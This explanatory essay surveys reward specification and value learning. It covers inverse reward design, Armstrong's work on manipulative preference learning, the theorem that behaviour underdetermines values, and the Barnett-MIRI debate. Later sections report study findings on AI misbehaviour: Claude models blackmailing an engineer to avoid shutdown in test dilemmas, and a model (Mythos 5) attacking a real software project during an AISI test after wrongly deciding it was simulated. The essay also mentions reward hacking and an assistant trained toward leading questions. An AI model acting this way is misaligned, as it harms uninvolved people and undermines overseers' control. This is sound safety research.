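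Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on a campus with paths and lawns. Going around a lawn takes 14 steps, while crossing it takes 10, including 4 on grass. The designer chooses a reward that subtracts 1 point for each step and also penalizes steps on grass, so the robot goes around.

If walking on grass does no harm, the penalty wastes 4 points. If each step on grass does 3 points of damage, crossing loses 22 points in total and the penalty saves 8. With β = 1 and a choice between only two proxies, with and without the penalty, the designer would include it 99.97 percent of the time if grass matters, but only 1.8 percent if it doesn't. The penalty is strong evidence that grass matters, because the designer is about 56 times as likely to include it in that case.

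The robot then moves to a campus with a frozen pond. Its reward gives ice no penalty, but this is no evidence about how harmful ice is, because the training campus had no ice and the designer would have written the same reward whatever penalty ice deserved. If the robot initially considers it equally likely that ice is harmless or that it deserves a penalty of 10 points per step, reading the reward doesn't change those probabilities. A route with 5 steps on ice that saves 30 points before any ice penalty gains 5 points on average but loses 20 in the worse case. A cautious robot would go around the pond or ask the designer.

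Inverse reward design improves on reading the reward literally, which gives zero weight to anything the reward doesn't mention. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that inverse reward design reduced reward hacking in the original experiments and made agents avoid risks in unfamiliar states. The survey also describes systems that identify the states they are most uncertain about and ask users about them.

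The method helps less when the proxy fails in training. The CoastRunners reward failed in the same game the researchers had chosen it for. A system that assumed the reward had worked well there would infer that the researchers probably wanted the boat to circle in the lagoon.

The robot also has to recognize ice as something new. *Active Inverse Reward Design* represents each proxy as a weighted sum of features that someone specified or a system learned beforehand. If no feature distinguishes ice from pavement, the robot will cross the pond as if it were pavement. But a robot that treats every unfamiliar object as a possible disaster may never deliver anything.

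### Learning preferences during deployment

A system could also keep learning what people want while they use it, as Marklund and colleagues suggest. This reduces what designers must write in advance, but it can give the system a reason to influence what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when some kinds of agents have this problem.

Suppose a household assistant doesn't know whether the family wants it to clean or to cook, and the two are equally likely. The assistant is good at cleaning, which would earn 10 points, and poor at cooking, which would earn 4. If the family's answer determines which task earns points, asking an honest question earns an average of 7 points. Asking a leading question that makes the family answer "cleaning" 90 percent of the time earns an average of 9.4, so training would favor the leading question.

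Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. In this example, designers could make the assistant indifferent by adding 6 points whenever the answer is "cooking", so that both answers lead to 10 points. The assistant would then gain nothing from asking either a leading question or an honest one, so designers would need another way to encourage honest questions.

Another solution is to make the score depend on what the family wants and treat its answer only as evidence of that. If doing the wrong task earns nothing, the honest question still leads to 7 points. The leading question now leads to only 5, because the answer carries no information and the assistant's best option is to clean without knowing whether the family wants that. This design assumes that the family wanted something definite before the assistant asked. It also requires the assistant to infer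 what the family wants from its words and actions.

### Why behavior does not determine values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that even complete knowledge of a person's behavior is not enough to infer what the person values, and that preferring simple explanations does not help.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An AI system can observe the resulting policy,

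π = p(R)

but it has to guess both p and R. Suppose someone plays chess and usually loses. Each row of the following table explains every move:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Tries to get it but makes ordinary mistakes |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly rational |
| To avoid exactly these moves | Perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what they want least |
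| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever they want |
| To lose | Tries to avoid it but makes ordinary mistakes |

Neither watching more games nor asking the player can show which of the five explanations is correct. All five predict the same move in every position, and the player's answer would be another piece of behavior to explain.

An AI system that cannot tell whether the true reward is R or −R risks at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose that under R, the best policy earns 100 points and the worst earns 0. A system whose policy earns 60 falls 40 short of the best. If the true reward is −R, the best policy earns 0 and this one earns −60, so it falls 60 short. The two shortfalls add up to 100 for any policy, so one of them must be at least 50.

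Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by description complexity and show that it does not favor the realistic explanation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any planner p and reward R that fit the behavior. A short instruction to apply p to R produces the policy π.
2. Use π to build a new reward, R_π, that gives 1 point for whatever action π takes in each situation and 0 for every other action.
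3. A fully rational planner picks the action with the highest reward, so it turns R_π back into π.
4. A fully anti-rational planner picks the action with the lowest reward, so it turns −R_π back into π.

Each step adds only a few fixed instructions. If c is their total length, then

K(rational planner, R_π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The same limit holds for the anti-rational planner with −R_π. The limit applies to every pair (p, R) that fits, including the simplest one, so no explanation can be much simpler than these two. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any explanation also adds only a few instructions, so we cannot use simplicity to tell even whether the player wants to win or to lose.

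Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would need to include the strength of this effect, which seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine. If such details add a million bits, a prior that halves the probability with each bit would make the absurd explanations 2^1,000,000 times more probable. All these results assume a reasonable programming language.

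Practical methods avoid the problem by making an assumption about the planner, commonly that people usually choose the better option and make mistakes at random. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. Suppose someone wants to exercise in the evening but watches television nine nights out of ten. A system that assumes the probability of each choice is proportional to e raised to its value would assign television a value ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than exercise. Observing the person for another year would increase the system's confidence in this error.

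Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, because observation cannot supply them. They point out that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. *Normative assumptions* proposes treating expressions of regret as evidence that an action was a mistake. Other assumptions would have to balance this one, since a system might otherwise minimize regret. The system could also ask people when their regret is genuine.

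In the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong and a reader disagree about how many assumptions a system would need. The reader describes picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and argues that this single example rules out the explanations that reverse a person's values. Armstrong replies that a huge number of other wrong explanations would remain, and that excluding them all amounts to writing out the right values by hand. The reader expects a few simple tests on a large body of data to exclude most of the harmful ones.

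The theorem doesn't settle this, because it shows only that some assumption is necessary. "People are usually right about what they want" is a short assumption that excludes the explanation in which the chess player wants to lose. But it isn't quite true. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with details as trivial as question order. A short reference to human values may therefore be possible, but its author has to choose a rule for interpreting behavior, and a wrong rule can do as much damage as a wrong reward.

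### The dispute over language models that understand values

Language models learn many such rules from text in which people explain their aims and admit their mistakes. Barnett argues that this makes one part of the alignment problem easier than researchers at MIRI once suggested. His main evidence is OpenAI's GPT-4, which generally did what users meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

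Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from solving what MIRI called the value identification problem. A system might understand what people value but lie about it or refuse to answer. Solving the problem requires a function that people can use to judge how good any outcome would be. Barnett argues that GPT-4 came close because it openly distinguished good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. He does not claim that GPT-4 solved the separate problem of getting a system to pursue good outcomes.

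Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger reply that they never doubted advanced AI would understand human values. They think making a system care about those values is much harder. In the discussion of Barnett's post, MIRI's defenders also denied ever suggesting that progress in language processing would remove much of the difficulty.

MIRI's older writings support both sides. Its 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, warns that a system clever enough to work out its designers' goals would not necessarily pursue them, just as people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway. But the same document calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks.

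In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett concludes that MIRI expected it to be hard both to specify values and to get a system to pursue them, and the quotations support this. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach GPT-4's level of language ability so early.

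Whether GPT-4 nearly solved the problem depends on what the function is for. Barnett considers human-level judgment adequate and a higher standard unreasonable. That may be right for a model that carries out ordinary requests. But a system that searched for the outcome the function rated highest would be far more likely to select one that the function had wrongly rated highly, as in the argument about siren worlds. The two sides may also mean different things by human values. A language model can readily report what people say they want, but nobody can check its predictions of what they would endorse after idealized reflection.

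Barnett also argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4's good behavior probably reflects more than an understanding of human morality. He accepts that the model might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalizes well, as other properties of such models do. He adds that this does not immediately imply systems smarter than people will be easy to align.

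An incident in July 2026 bears on the difference between judging and acting. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. The people it targeted had nothing to do with the test, and the attempt caused no real-world harm.

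In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other models from several companies, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

This supports MIRI's point that a correct judgment does not guarantee correct behavior. It is weaker evidence that the model understood the harm while acting and did not care. While reasoning during the task, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of a simulation. The conclusion might have been an honest error or a convenient excuse, and the reasoning alone doesn't show which. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure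 even when a model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

Developers could still use the separate answers to screen actions. Before any risky action, they could put the direct question to the model and block the action if the answer is that it would harm real people. This would stop some attacks even if the answer didn't influence the acting model's choices, but it would fail whenever the answer was wrong.

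### Testing a rulebook on hard cases

Rulebooks such as OpenAI's Model Spec rely on a model's understanding to apply general principles to cases the text does not mention. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works when principles conflict.

The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that could only be satisfied by trading one value against the other. It also wrote versions in which the user already favored one of the two values. In one example, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50 percent, with no caveats.

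The process produced more than 410,000 requests, and Zhang and colleagues kept about 300,000 that differed enough from one another. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. A language model then scored each answer on each of the request's two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores across models, using the larger of the results for the two values, and counted 1.5 or more as high. For two models, that means scores at least 3 points apart, such as one neutral answer and one that strongly favors the value.

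At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Since the companies want different things from their models, this alone does not reveal a fault in any rulebook. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged each answer against the full text, and an answer failed if most of the judges found it noncompliant or ambiguous. The results for 1,000 requests of each kind were:

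| Requests | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is unsurprising, because the more the answers differ, the more likely it is that one of them breaks a rule. The last column is more informative, because five very different answers should be more likely to include an acceptable one. If all of them fail, the rules themselves may conflict. Zhang and colleagues sorted the requests by how much OpenAI's models disagreed. All five failed on 9.7 percent of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7 percent of those with the least. The researchers read the failures and found contradictory principles and ambiguous wording.

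The judges also disagreed about what the text required. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 70 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, was 0.42:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that the judges would have agreed about 48 percent of the time by chance. Much of their disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. In other cases, all the judges accepted answers that took completely different approaches, so the text gave no guidance on which was better.

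Where the rules left room for interpretation, models from different companies tended to favor different values: ethical responsibility for Claude, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for the OpenAI and xAI models. A short text therefore did not determine a single way of behaving, because the result depended on each model's existing tendencies.

These requests were much harder than ordinary ones, since Zhang and colleagues designed them to force a conflict. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec since then. When all five models failed, the cause could also be a weakness they share rather than a fault in the text. Even among the requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed, about 95 percent were passed by at least one of the five, so most of these conflicts had an answer the judges accepted.

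### Teaching a model the reasons for its rules

A clear rulebook still has to change what a model does in situations that its training never covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to achieve this. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes this mainly to training that had consisted largely of conversations and had not covered situations where a model acts by using tools.

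They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

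Repeatedly showing the model the right action had little effect, but examples that also explained the action worked much better. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, but training on them still improved the model's behavior when it had to act. They worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit.

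To produce this advice, Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution as closely as possible. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time. This suggests that a written text can affect behavior in cases unlike anything in the training examples. The rewriting probably made the answers more thoughtful in other ways too, so the constitution may not explain the whole effect.

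Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AI systems behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. They warn that a model trained this way might learn to recite the constitution without adopting its values. The remaining 19 percent shows that the model missed much of the constitution's purpose. They expect larger sets of documents to lower the rate further.

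A low rate of misbehavior on one test can also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But the training had taught it how to behave in that kind of dilemma, and in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Explaining the reasons for a rule seems to help a model apply it more widely, but Mythos 5 made its attack during the UK institute's test two months after Anthropic published these results. Developers still have to test a model in each new kind of situation to find out whether it applies the rule there.
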